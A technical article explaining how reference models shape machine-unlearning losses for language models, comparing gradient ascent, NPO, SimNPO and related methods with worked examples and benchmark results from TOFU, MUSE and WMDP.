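# Reference models in language-model unlearning: how they guide forgetting and how they limit it

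## Unlearning and the two roles of a reference model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain material. In a language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, the material might be a person's private details, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Part of the demand comes from privacy law, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers on the subject published since 2021.

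The usual set-up splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds those on which behaviour should stay the same. The starting model is the model before unlearning, which still has the unwanted knowledge. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the ideal by definition, and is also called the oracle or the clean model.

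Hardly anyone can build the retrained model, because training a large language model again for every deletion request costs too much and, as Qiu and colleagues point out, outside auditors often have no access to the training data. Researchers avoid these problems by adding the unwanted material themselves. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) both start with a base model that has not seen the test material, then fine-tune one copy on all of it and another on only the retain portion. The second copy serves as the retrained model and requires only a short training run. Researchers can therefore often measure how close a method comes to the ideal, which a company with a real deletion request cannot do.

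### Gradient ascent

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a model can follow the words "The author was born in" with only three tokens, Karachi, Lima and Oslo, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that Karachi is the answer the model should forget.

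Ordinary training raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct text. Gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest unlearning method for language models, runs that backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where x is a prompt, y the answer to forget, and π_θ(y|x) the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that answer. The hope is that climbing the training loss roughly undoes the earlier descent.

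A logarithm has no lowest value, so the optimiser can keep lowering the loss forever. Reducing Karachi's probability to 0.01 brings the loss to about −4.6, and reducing it to 0.0001 brings it to about −9.2. The slope of the loss with respect to Karachi's own logit is one minus Karachi's probability, so it rises from 0.335 at the start to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01, which means the push is strongest after the fact has already gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made this argument with a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization* and proved that, for logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps.

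The damage spreads to the model's other text because the same weights produce it. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on a TOFU task, utility (performance on everything the model was not meant to forget) quickly dropped to zero. Resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly, then fell too. They called this catastrophic collapse. A variant with extra training on the retain set still answered a question about an author's name by repeating one meaningless syllable.

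Such an extra term is standard. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, write the general unlearning loss as a forget term plus a weighted term that protects the rest of the model's behaviour. The protective term counteracts the collapse, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

### KL divergence

One common protective term compares the model's predictions with those of another model, and for that one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

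$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

summed over all tokens t. Take P to be a model that never learned where the author was born and gives each of the three cities a probability of one third, and Q to be the starting model above. The three terms are −0.230 for Karachi, 0.103 for Lima and 0.436 for Oslo, and they add up to 0.309. With the two models swapped the answer is 0.266, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal.

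Maini and colleagues tested a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty that grows as the model's predictions on the retain set diverge from those of the starting model. After two passes through the data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way began a plausible sentence about an author's career and then got stuck repeating the word "running". The penalty on the retain set did not keep the model's output coherent on other text.

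### Direct preference optimization

A loss that does have a floor came from a different field. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to train language models on human preferences: pairs of answers to the same prompt x, one that people preferred (y_w, for "win") and one they rejected (y_l, for "lose"). Their method, DPO, minimises

$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

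The first fraction divides the current model's probability for the preferred answer by the probability that a frozen reference model, π_ref, gives it. The logarithm of such a fraction, called a log-ratio, is positive if the current model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The second fraction does the same for the rejected answer. β sets how much a given log-ratio affects the loss. The sigmoid function σ maps the difference between the two scaled log-ratios to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns that value into a loss that approaches zero as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises further above the rejected answer's. Training normally starts with the two models identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

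The gradient shows why this behaves better than gradient ascent. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, but both changes are scaled by a gradient weight that depends on how wrongly the model still ranks the two answers. Apart from a constant β, this weight starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to rank them correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, they found that the model could degenerate.

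DPO derives from an older objective that rewards a model for good answers and subtracts a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is reliable, and it stops the model from settling on a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues solved that objective algebraically. The resulting loss has no explicit penalty, and the reference appears only in the denominators of its probability ratios. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes the KL constraint as implicit. The reference is normally a copy of the model from before preference training, and it does not have to be a model of good behaviour. If that copy is missing, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the preferred answers to get closer to the distribution that the data came from.

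Unlearning does not fit this framework well, because the forget set contains answers to reject but none to prefer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the loss term for preferred answers.

### Moving away and moving towards

Unlearning methods that borrow DPO's loss also need a reference model, and the obvious candidate is the starting model. Because the starting model was trained on the data to be forgotten, it serves on the forget set as something to move away from. Other methods use a reference in the opposite way, as a stand-in for the retrained model, whose predictions the current model should match. A reference used this way is often called a teacher.

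In the three-city example, when the starting model is the reference, the training signal for the forgotten fact contains only Karachi's original probability of 0.665, which the current model should go well below. The comparison doesn't specify how far below, or whether the freed probability should go to Lima or Oslo. With a stand-in that gives each city one third, Karachi should fall to one third and the other two should rise to one third. If the stand-in's probabilities are wrong, the model learns them just as closely.

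The same starting model can also appear twice in a single loss, where one term pushes the trained model away from it on the forget set and another keeps the trained model close to it on the retain set. Its role in each term depends on the term's sign and the data used for the comparison.

*Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (Chen, Wang and Huang, 2021), which concerns neural networks in general, gives an early account of what a reference should be, but only in the second role. It sets two conditions: the reference must not have trained on the forget data, and its weights should be distributed as similarly as possible to the original model's. The first condition ensures that the reference moves the model in the right direction, and the second limits the damage. They argued that a reference that had not trained on the forget data, but whose weights were too different, would ruin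 the model while removing the data's influence. They thought a fully retrained model would be the best reference if it did not take so long to produce. Instead, they trained one faster on a random subset of the retain data, then used KL divergence to pull the original model's outputs on the forget data towards the reference's. They reported that the method was 15 times faster than retraining. Their formal definition is looser than the conditions they describe, since it compares the two models' outputs on the retained data and does not mention weights.

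By these conditions, the starting model is as close as a reference can be but fails the other test completely. That failure doesn't make it a bad reference, because its role is to record what the model knew before unlearning, and an exact copy of the weights does this without error. One can still ask whether dividing by its probabilities makes the gradient weight shrink at the right moment for each example. The quality of a stand-in for the retrained model depends on how closely it matches what that model would have predicted on the forget set, and anything the stand-in has kept of the forget data passes to the model that copies it. CALIBURN, a method that replaces the reference with the model's own confidence, starts from the claim that reference quality limits unlearning methods borrowed from preference training. What "quality" means in that claim depends on the reference's role.

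### The benchmarks

Most of the numbers in this field come from four benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls one of them, TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the de facto testbed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model is fine-tuned on all the pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

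TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained model on the forget set. For each question, it uses a ratio: the model's average probability for five false answers divided by its probability for a paraphrase of the true one, with all probabilities adjusted for length. A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the distributions of these ratios in the two models. Higher is better, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test finds no significant difference between them. Forgetting too much also lowers the score, because the unlearned model then gives the true answer a much lower probability than the retrained model does. Scores for different forget sets do not compare well, because 40 questions give the test much less power than 400. Lower power makes it easier to exceed 0.05,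 but none of the four methods in the original paper did so even on the smallest set. The companion score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. It runs from 0 to 1, higher is better, and a single very poor measurement can make the whole score low.

MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. It measures how closely the unlearned model continues a passage from the forget set word for word, how well it answers questions about that set, and how well it answers questions about the retain set, as a measure of utility. A fourth score, privacy leakage, uses an attack that guesses from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The score compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on the retrained model. Zero is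 best, a large negative value means too little forgetting, and a large positive value means too much.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set (lower is better) | Knowledge, forget set (lower is better) | Privacy leakage (near 0 is best) | Knowledge, retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: starting model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
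| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Books: starting model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model does not score zero on the forget set, because some continuations and answers are guessable. A lower score is therefore better only down to the retrained model's score, and a score of zero is a warning sign. On the news articles, gradient ascent left a model that could do nothing, yet its privacy score was less than a point outside the range of −5 to 5 that Lee and colleagues count as a pass.

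The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, instead tests for hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 3,668 four-option questions from experts, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the dangerous kind, so publishing them does little harm. Lower accuracy is better, down to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Models did not acquire this knowledge through a separate fine-tuning step, so WMDP comes with no retrained model and uses chance accuracy as a substitute for the ideal.

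Researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a general test introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Higher scores are better, and guessing again gives 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this pairing and reports that WMDP accuracy falls while MMLU accuracy holds up. MMLU is a rather lenient check on an unlearned model, though. It is scored only on which of the letters A to D gets the highest probability, so a model can keep its score after losing the ability to write a sensible paragraph.

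## Negative preference optimization: moving away from the starting model

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO as a replacement for gradient ascent that eases off once an answer has become unlikely.

### The loss

Deleting the preferred answer's log-ratio from the DPO loss leaves −log σ(−β log(π_θ/π_ref)). Since σ(−z) equals 1/(1 + e^z), the negative logarithm becomes log(1 + e^z), and the NPO loss is

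$$L_{NPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The factor 2/β only rescales the loss. At the first step the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the loss is (2/β) log 2, or 13.9 when β is 0.1. As the answer's probability falls towards zero, so does the loss, and the 1 inside the logarithm keeps it from going negative. Without the 1, this would be the gradient ascent loss again, apart from a constant factor and a term that training cannot change.

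### The gradient weight

Write p for the current model's probability for the answer and r for the reference's. Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+r^{\beta}}$$

This gradient weight is 1 when p equals r, approaches 0 as p falls far below r, and approaches 2 as p rises far above r.

If training has lowered the answer's log-probability by 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), the answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the ratio p/r raised to the power β is e^(−1), or 0.368, and the weight is 2 × 0.368/1.368, or about 0.54. The weight falls to 0.095 after a drop of 30 nats and to 0.013 after 50 nats.

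The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 40-token answer becomes 22,000 times less likely, a loss of 10 nats, when each token keeps 78% of its former probability. Such an answer is still quite easy to extract, so it makes sense that the weight falls slowly and is not yet well below a half. On a one-token answer, however, β = 0.1 hardly reduces the weight at all. When the probability of Karachi has fallen from 0.665 to 0.01, the weight is still 0.79, and the push on Karachi's logit is more than twice what it was at the start. At β = 1 the weight would be 0.03.

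β therefore decides how far NPO departs from gradient ascent. As β goes to 0, p^β and r^β both approach 1, so the weight approaches 1 for every example, whatever the two models predict. The loss behaves accordingly. Once the constant (2/β) log 2 is subtracted, what remains tends to log p − log r, and log r does not depend on the weights being trained. Gradient ascent is thus the limiting case of NPO. At the other extreme, a very large β makes the weight a switch that is near 2 above the reference's probability and near 0 below it.

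The NPO loss uses the reference model to scale its updates, but no part of the loss rewards matching the reference. A KL penalty is at its minimum when the two distributions are equal, and its gradient is zero there. At the same point, NPO's gradient weight is 1, so the update is the same as in ordinary gradient ascent.

### How fast the model moves away

Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves a logistic-regression model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, as described earlier. They proved in the same theorem that under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

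The theorem covers a two-class logistic model that takes gradient steps on the forget set alone. It assumes that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are forget examples, that the examples are linearly independent, and that the starting weights and the inputs have bounded length. Any two examples must also be nearly orthogonal, with an inner product no larger than a constant divided by the number of examples. For NPO, the step size must be at most 1. "Distance" here includes only weight changes that alter the model's scores on the forget examples.

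The logarithm comes from the gradient weight. Once p is far below r, the weight is roughly 2(p/r)^β, so each further nat of forgetting shrinks the next step by a constant factor. At β = 0.1, forgetting another 23 nats multiplies the total number of steps by about ten. The model still drifts without limit, but very slowly. The assumption about right angles fits language models badly, since twenty questions about one fictitious author share much of their wording and a step on one example will move the others.

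In a small experiment that went somewhat beyond those assumptions, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples and measured, on each set, its KL divergence from a retrained classifier. Gradient ascent and NPO both came very close to the retrained classifier on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, the divergence then kept growing under gradient ascent, even with extra training on those examples, but levelled off under NPO with the same extra training.

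### The 2024 experiments on TOFU

The original paper's evidence for language models comes from TOFU. Zhang and colleagues ran each method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for ten passes through the forget set and averaged the results over five random seeds. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, several older methods exceeded the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05, and the three versions of NPO scored close to perfect. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

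On the 1% task, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed. Stopping at exactly the right step would have produced a decent model, but that step varied from task to task with no visible pattern. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there. This stability matters more in practice than a higher peak, because a company without a retrained model cannot measure forget quality and so cannot tell when to stop. The headline comparison is generous to every method, since it plots each one at the epoch where its forget quality was highest.

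Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set. NPO with retain training was the only method to pass at 20% and 30% of the data. At 50% it failed, with a forget quality of about 0.001, but still did much better than the alternatives. Multiplying the retain term by 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 with utility above 0.55, and a multiplier of 12 did the same for forgetting 90% of the data. For all these larger tasks, they computed forget quality on the questions of the standard 10% forget set, so the scores cover only part of what the model was meant to forget.

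Surprisingly, the retain term also improved forgetting. On the 10% task, raising its multiplier from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, and forget quality dropped only beyond 2. Zhang and colleagues suspected that retain training preserves the shape of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. The result is a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much like what the retrained model produces. Part of the success on the 50% task is therefore due to the retain data rather than the NPO loss.

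They also measured each model's KL divergence from the starting model on the forget set. The divergence grew very large under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. Some earlier methods had tried to maximise this divergence directly. These runs suggest that doing so is a mistake, and that a method that moves a model away from its starting point needs a way to limit the distance.

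Newer models show a side effect that the 2024 tests did not measure. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) applied NPO to the 5% TOFU task with Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B. A language model acting as judge accepted 19% and 14% of the two models' answers to questions about the forgotten authors. When the prompt contained the forgotten fact, the judge still accepted only 81% and 84%, although the models could have read the answer from the prompt. Peng and colleagues argue that a penalty on an answer's probability carries over to prompts that contain the answer. They added a KL penalty to keep the model close to the starting model on those prompts. This raised the two figures to 98% and 95% but slightly weakened forgetting, with 25% and 20% of answers accepted when the prompt did not contain the fact.

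### Preferring "I don't know"

One can also keep the full DPO loss by supplying a preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with β = 0.1, using the forget-set answer as the rejected one and "I don't know", or a similar phrase, as the preferred one. Both log-ratios use the starting model as the reference.

Unlike NPO, DPO trains the model toward a refusal, which specifies where some of the freed probability should go. But this also makes it possible to lower the loss without forgetting. DPO's gradient weight depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the refusal and the answer to be forgotten. A model that has never refused such questions gives the refusal a very low probability, so training can raise it a lot. If training raises the refusal's log-probability by 30 nats and leaves the other answer's unchanged, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.047. Training then almost stops,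 although the answer to be forgotten is still as likely as it was under the starting model.

In the TOFU runs, models trained with refusals began to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions, probably because they had been trained to give the same short answer to every question in the forget set. A refusal is also the wrong target if the aim is to imitate the retrained model. That model has learned to answer questions about fictitious authors in full sentences, and it makes something up when asked about one who wasn't in its training data. Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals may be enough for someone who only wants to suppress certain outputs.

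### Which model is the reference?

The original method uses the starting model as the reference, but some later papers use a different one. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used NPO as a baseline for models that take images as well as text. They describe its reference as an oracle fine-tuned only on the retain set, although their appendix also calls it a model trained on the entire dataset, a few lines before repeating the retain-only description. Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, also give NPO a reference trained only on retain data. Both papers print the same loss as Zhang and colleagues, so readers can't see the change from the formula alone.

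The change can nearly double the weight at the first step. Suppose the reference trained on retain data gives an answer 30 nats less log-probability than the starting model does, as one would expect if most of the answer's probability came from the forget set. At the first step, p is then 30 nats above r, so with β = 0.1 the weight is 2 × e^3/(e^3 + 1), or about 1.9 instead of 1. The table compares both versions as the answer loses probability.

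| Log-probability lost since the start (nats) | Weight, starting model as reference | Weight, retain-only model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.76 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

With the starting model as the reference, NPO's updates begin to weaken relative to gradient ascent from the first step. With the retain-only model as the reference, NPO lowers an answer's probability more strongly than gradient ascent until the answer is as unlikely as it would be for a model never trained on it, and the weight falls to 0.54 only 10 nats beyond that point. The weights also differ between examples. The weight starts near 1 for an answer that the retain-only model could have guessed and near 2 for an answer known only from the forget set, so training concentrates on what the model learned from the forget set. The forget term also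 gains strength against the retain term, if there is one. Without these two effects, doubling every weight would matter little, because the AdamW optimiser used in most of this work largely cancels the overall scale of a loss.

The retain-only reference still does not act as a target as a teacher would. In the three-city example, with a reference that gives each city one third, Karachi would still have a weight of 1 when its probability reached one third, so training would keep lowering it. A high β makes the reference act more like a target. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.9, which gives a weight of 1.98 when the answer is 5 nats above the reference and 0.02 when it is 5 nats below. Training with that setting would nearly stop just below the clean model's level. With the starting model as reference, the same β would nearly stop training after 5 nats of forgetting, which is very little for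 a 40-token answer.

On benchmarks built like TOFU, a retain-only reference is the same retrained model that unlearning is supposed to approximate, so anyone who had it could use it instead of running NPO. Goh and colleagues timed NPO at 17,817 seconds and gradient ascent with retain training at 10,961. They attribute most of NPO's extra time to preprocessing, which presumably includes training the reference.

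The NPO scores in these two papers are therefore not comparable with those on TOFU. Each paper reports only one version of NPO, so we can't tell from the results whether the different reference helped. On the 5% task with the Idefics2 model, Liu and colleagues found that NPO cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people from 53.8% to 43.3%, while gradient ascent cut it to 36.3% and did more damage elsewhere. NPO is usually the gentler method, as it was here, but β, the data and the type of model had all changed along with the reference.

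### Why the weighting helps

So far, the argument for NPO has been that the falling weight slows unlearning, so the model stops changing before it breaks down. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether the weight has any other effect. They used the dot product of two gradients, one from the unlearning loss and the other from the ordinary prediction loss on some set of texts. A negative value means that a step that lowers the unlearning loss will make the model worse at predicting those texts. Ideally, the value is large and negative on the forget set and near zero on everything else.

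With gradient ascent on the 5% TOFU task, the value on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the value on other data fell on a similar scale. Both drops were much smaller with NPO, and at β = 1 or 2 the damage to other data was smaller than the effect on the forget set. The average NPO weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0, as expected from the formula. NPO also tended to give more weight to examples whose removal did little harm to other data, so it was selecting among examples as well as stopping early.

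NPO's weighting was far from ideal. Examples that do little harm when removed often contribute little to forgetting, and NPO gave small weights to some examples that would have been both effective and harmless. Wang and colleagues also found that many examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did serious harm. A single weight for a whole answer is also crude, because it treats the name of a city the same as the word "the". Wang and colleagues therefore proposed token-wise NPO, which applies the NPO formula to each token separately, comparing the current and the starting model's probabilities for that token.

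Their other proposal, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), uses no reference model. It multiplies the gradient-ascent step for each token by p^α, where p is the current model's probability for that token and α is a setting. Under plain gradient ascent, the push on a token's logit levels off near 1 as p approaches 0, while WGA's weight makes it fade. With α = 1, the push on Karachi's logit is 0.22 at the start and 0.01 once its probability has reached 0.01. Wang and colleagues motivate the weight by noting that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so gradient ascent appears to put ever more emphasis on tokens that already have very low probability. This slightly overstates the problem, because the gradient of p shrinks along with p, which keeps the push from growing without limit.

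WGA and NPO also assign different weights at the start of training. NPO gives every example a weight of 1 at the first step, because it compares each example with its own starting value. WGA with α = 5, the setting used on the smaller TOFU tasks, gives a weight of 0.59 to a token with probability 0.9 and 0.0003 to a token with probability 0.2. WGA therefore acts almost entirely on tokens that the model predicts confidently, whether that confidence comes from memorised facts or from grammar.

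Wang and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, adding a KL penalty on retained data to each. These are the results for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama 2. The first two columns measure how much of a text the model still holds, and the last gives the logarithm of forget quality.

| Method | Forget text still held (lower is better) | Retain text still held (higher is better) | Utility (higher is better) | Log forget quality (nearer 0 is better) |
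|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | −44.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −20.9 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 | −12.2 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.64 | −13.5 |
| WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −24.9 |

NPO lost almost as much of the retain text as of the forget text. Both token-level methods did far better on the first three measures, and Wang and colleagues recommend WGA as the default, partly because it has only one setting to tune. But NPO had the best forget quality. The two rankings differ because Wang and colleagues want the knowledge removed as completely as possible, while forget quality also penalises a model for knowing less than the retrained one.

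Unlike NPO, WGA drops the reference and weights tokens separately, so its success doesn't prove that the reference is unnecessary. Token-wise NPO keeps the reference and achieves most of the same improvement, so much of the gain probably comes from the finer weighting. Token-wise NPO had better forget quality than WGA on this task but worse forget quality on the 5% task, where it scored the same as the starting model. No method in the table comes close to a forget quality of 0.05, which NPO had passed on the same task in 2024. Wang and colleagues trained for half as many epochs and protected the model with a KL penalty instead of ordinary retain training, and either change could explain some of the gap.

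### The cost of keeping a reference

Keeping a frozen second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Bronec and Helcl, 2025), an entry in a shared competition on unlearning, describes how to avoid keeping this copy.

NPO needs only the reference model's log-probability for each answer in the forget set. The reference never changes, so one can compute these numbers before training, save them and unload the model. The largest standard TOFU task requires 400 numbers. A KL penalty compares whole distributions, so it needs the reference's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Bronec and Helcl judged this too much to store for a large training set.

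They got round it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small add-on matrices. Where a layer computes Wx, the adapted layer computes Wx plus a scaled correction BAx, where A and B are long, thin matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each adapted weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have about 41,000 at the rank of 5 used in the competition. Switching off the corrections turns the network back into the reference model, so computing the reference's outputs requires a second pass through the network but no second copy in memory.

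The KL penalty that this made feasible had a modest benefit. On the competition's final score, which averages forgetting, a privacy test and MMLU, NPO with retain training reached 0.52 after 10 epochs and fell to 0.43 after 20. With a full-strength KL penalty added, it scored 0.33 after 10 epochs and 0.51 after 20. The penalty slowed training and made the stopping point less critical, but it did not raise the best score. The organisers' NPO baseline scored 0.19.

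The LoRA method works only if the reference is the starting model, since switching off the adapter restores that model. Saved log-probabilities work with any reference, including one trained on retain data, although someone has to train that model first. The original form of NPO has no KL penalty, so the reference has to run only once over the forget set.

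## SimNPO: the case for removing the reference model

NPO weights each answer's gradient by comparing the answer's current probability with its probability under the starting model. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this comparison puts training effort in the wrong places, and proposes SimNPO, a variant that omits it. Three of NPO's four inventors co-wrote the paper.

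### Reference model bias

The NPO loss falls as the model's probability of giving an answer drops relative to the starting model's. This drop can be a poor measure of whether the model still remembers the answer, a problem Fan and colleagues call reference model bias.

Suppose training lowers the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.09 and that of another from 0.01 to 0.001. Both have become ten times less likely, so NPO gives them the same weight, which is 0.89 at β = 0.1 or 0.18 at β = 1. But the model still produces the first answer about one time in eleven, while it hardly ever produced the second even before training. A worse problem is that NPO can give very different weights to two answers that are now equally likely. If both have a probability of 0.009 and β = 1, the weight is 0.02 for the answer that started at 0.9 and 0.95 for the one that started at 0.01.

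According to Fan and colleagues, NPO does too little unlearning on hard examples, which the starting model had memorised well, and too much on easy ones. The starting model had barely memorised the easy examples, so they need little or no unlearning, but NPO keeps lowering their probability. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Simplicity Prevails* adds that judging success against the starting model can be misleading about how well each example has been forgotten.

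Their second complaint concerns the start of training, when NPO's weight is exactly 1 at the first step. Fan and colleagues found that during the first pass through the 5% TOFU task, the weights varied a good deal but most were still close to 1. NPO therefore starts out much like gradient ascent, and in their runs it lost more utility in the early epochs than SimNPO did.

The first complaint applies only when the starting model is the reference. A reference trained only on retain data directs NPO's updates towards what the model knows only from the forget set, which is roughly what Fan and colleagues want, but someone would have to train that reference.

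### The SimNPO loss

Simply deleting the reference doesn't work. With the reference's probability set to 0, NPO's weight becomes the same constant for every example, and the method turns back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Their loss can be written as

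$$L_{SimNPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}\right)\right],\qquad \bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, p̄ is the geometric mean of their probabilities, and γ is a margin, normally 0. With γ = 0, the gradient-ascent step is multiplied by

$$W_{Sim}=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

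*LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, describes this weight as depending only on the current model's absolute likelihood. In one sense, though, SimNPO still has a reference, because the second factor is NPO's weight with the reference's probability set to 1. SimNPO in effect compares every answer with an imaginary model that is certain of it. A positive γ lowers this fixed probability, which keeps the weight high for longer. Fan and colleagues found that a larger γ reduced utility, and they kept γ at 0.

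On the 5% TOFU task, the starting model gives the forget answers an average token probability of about 0.99, and the retrained model gives them about 0.15. With β = 2.5, the middle of the range that Fan and colleagues searched, the second factor is 0.99 when p̄ is 0.99, 0.30 when p̄ is 0.5, and 0.017 when p̄ is 0.15. SimNPO's push has therefore nearly vanished by the time an answer's probability falls to the retrained model's average. This works well if the retrained model gives all the answers about the same low probability. But if an answer were partly guessable and the retrained model gave it an average token probability of 0.7, the factor would still be 0.58 at that point, and training would push the answer well below the retrained model's level.

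These numbers also weaken the second complaint against NPO. For an answer that the starting model has memorised, SimNPO's second factor starts at 0.99, almost the same as NPO's 1. SimNPO therefore also begins as gradient ascent on such answers, except that it divides each step by the answer's length. The two methods differ much more on an answer that the model never learned. NPO gives it a weight of 1 at the first step, whereas SimNPO's second factor is already close to 0.

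### Long and short answers

Suppose two answers have 100 and 10 tokens, and the starting model gives every token in both a log-probability of −0.01, which training later lowers to −0.5. The table shows the weights for NPO with β = 0.1 and SimNPO with β = 2.5. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the weight times the number of tokens roughly measures the total push on the answer.

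| Method and stage | Weight, 100 tokens | Weight, 10 tokens | Total push, 100 tokens | Total push, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, start | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| NPO, later | 0.015 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| SimNPO, start | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO, later | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

NPO at first pushes ten times harder on the long answer than on the short one. Its push on the long answer then drops sharply, because that answer's total log-probability has fallen by 49 nats, compared with only 4.9 for the short answer. SimNPO gives the two answers the same total push whenever their average log-probabilities per token are equal.

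To see whether length matters in practice, Fan and colleagues split the forget set of the 5% TOFU task in half by answer length. NPO passed the forget-quality test on both halves, but as they predicted, it scored lower on the shorter half (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

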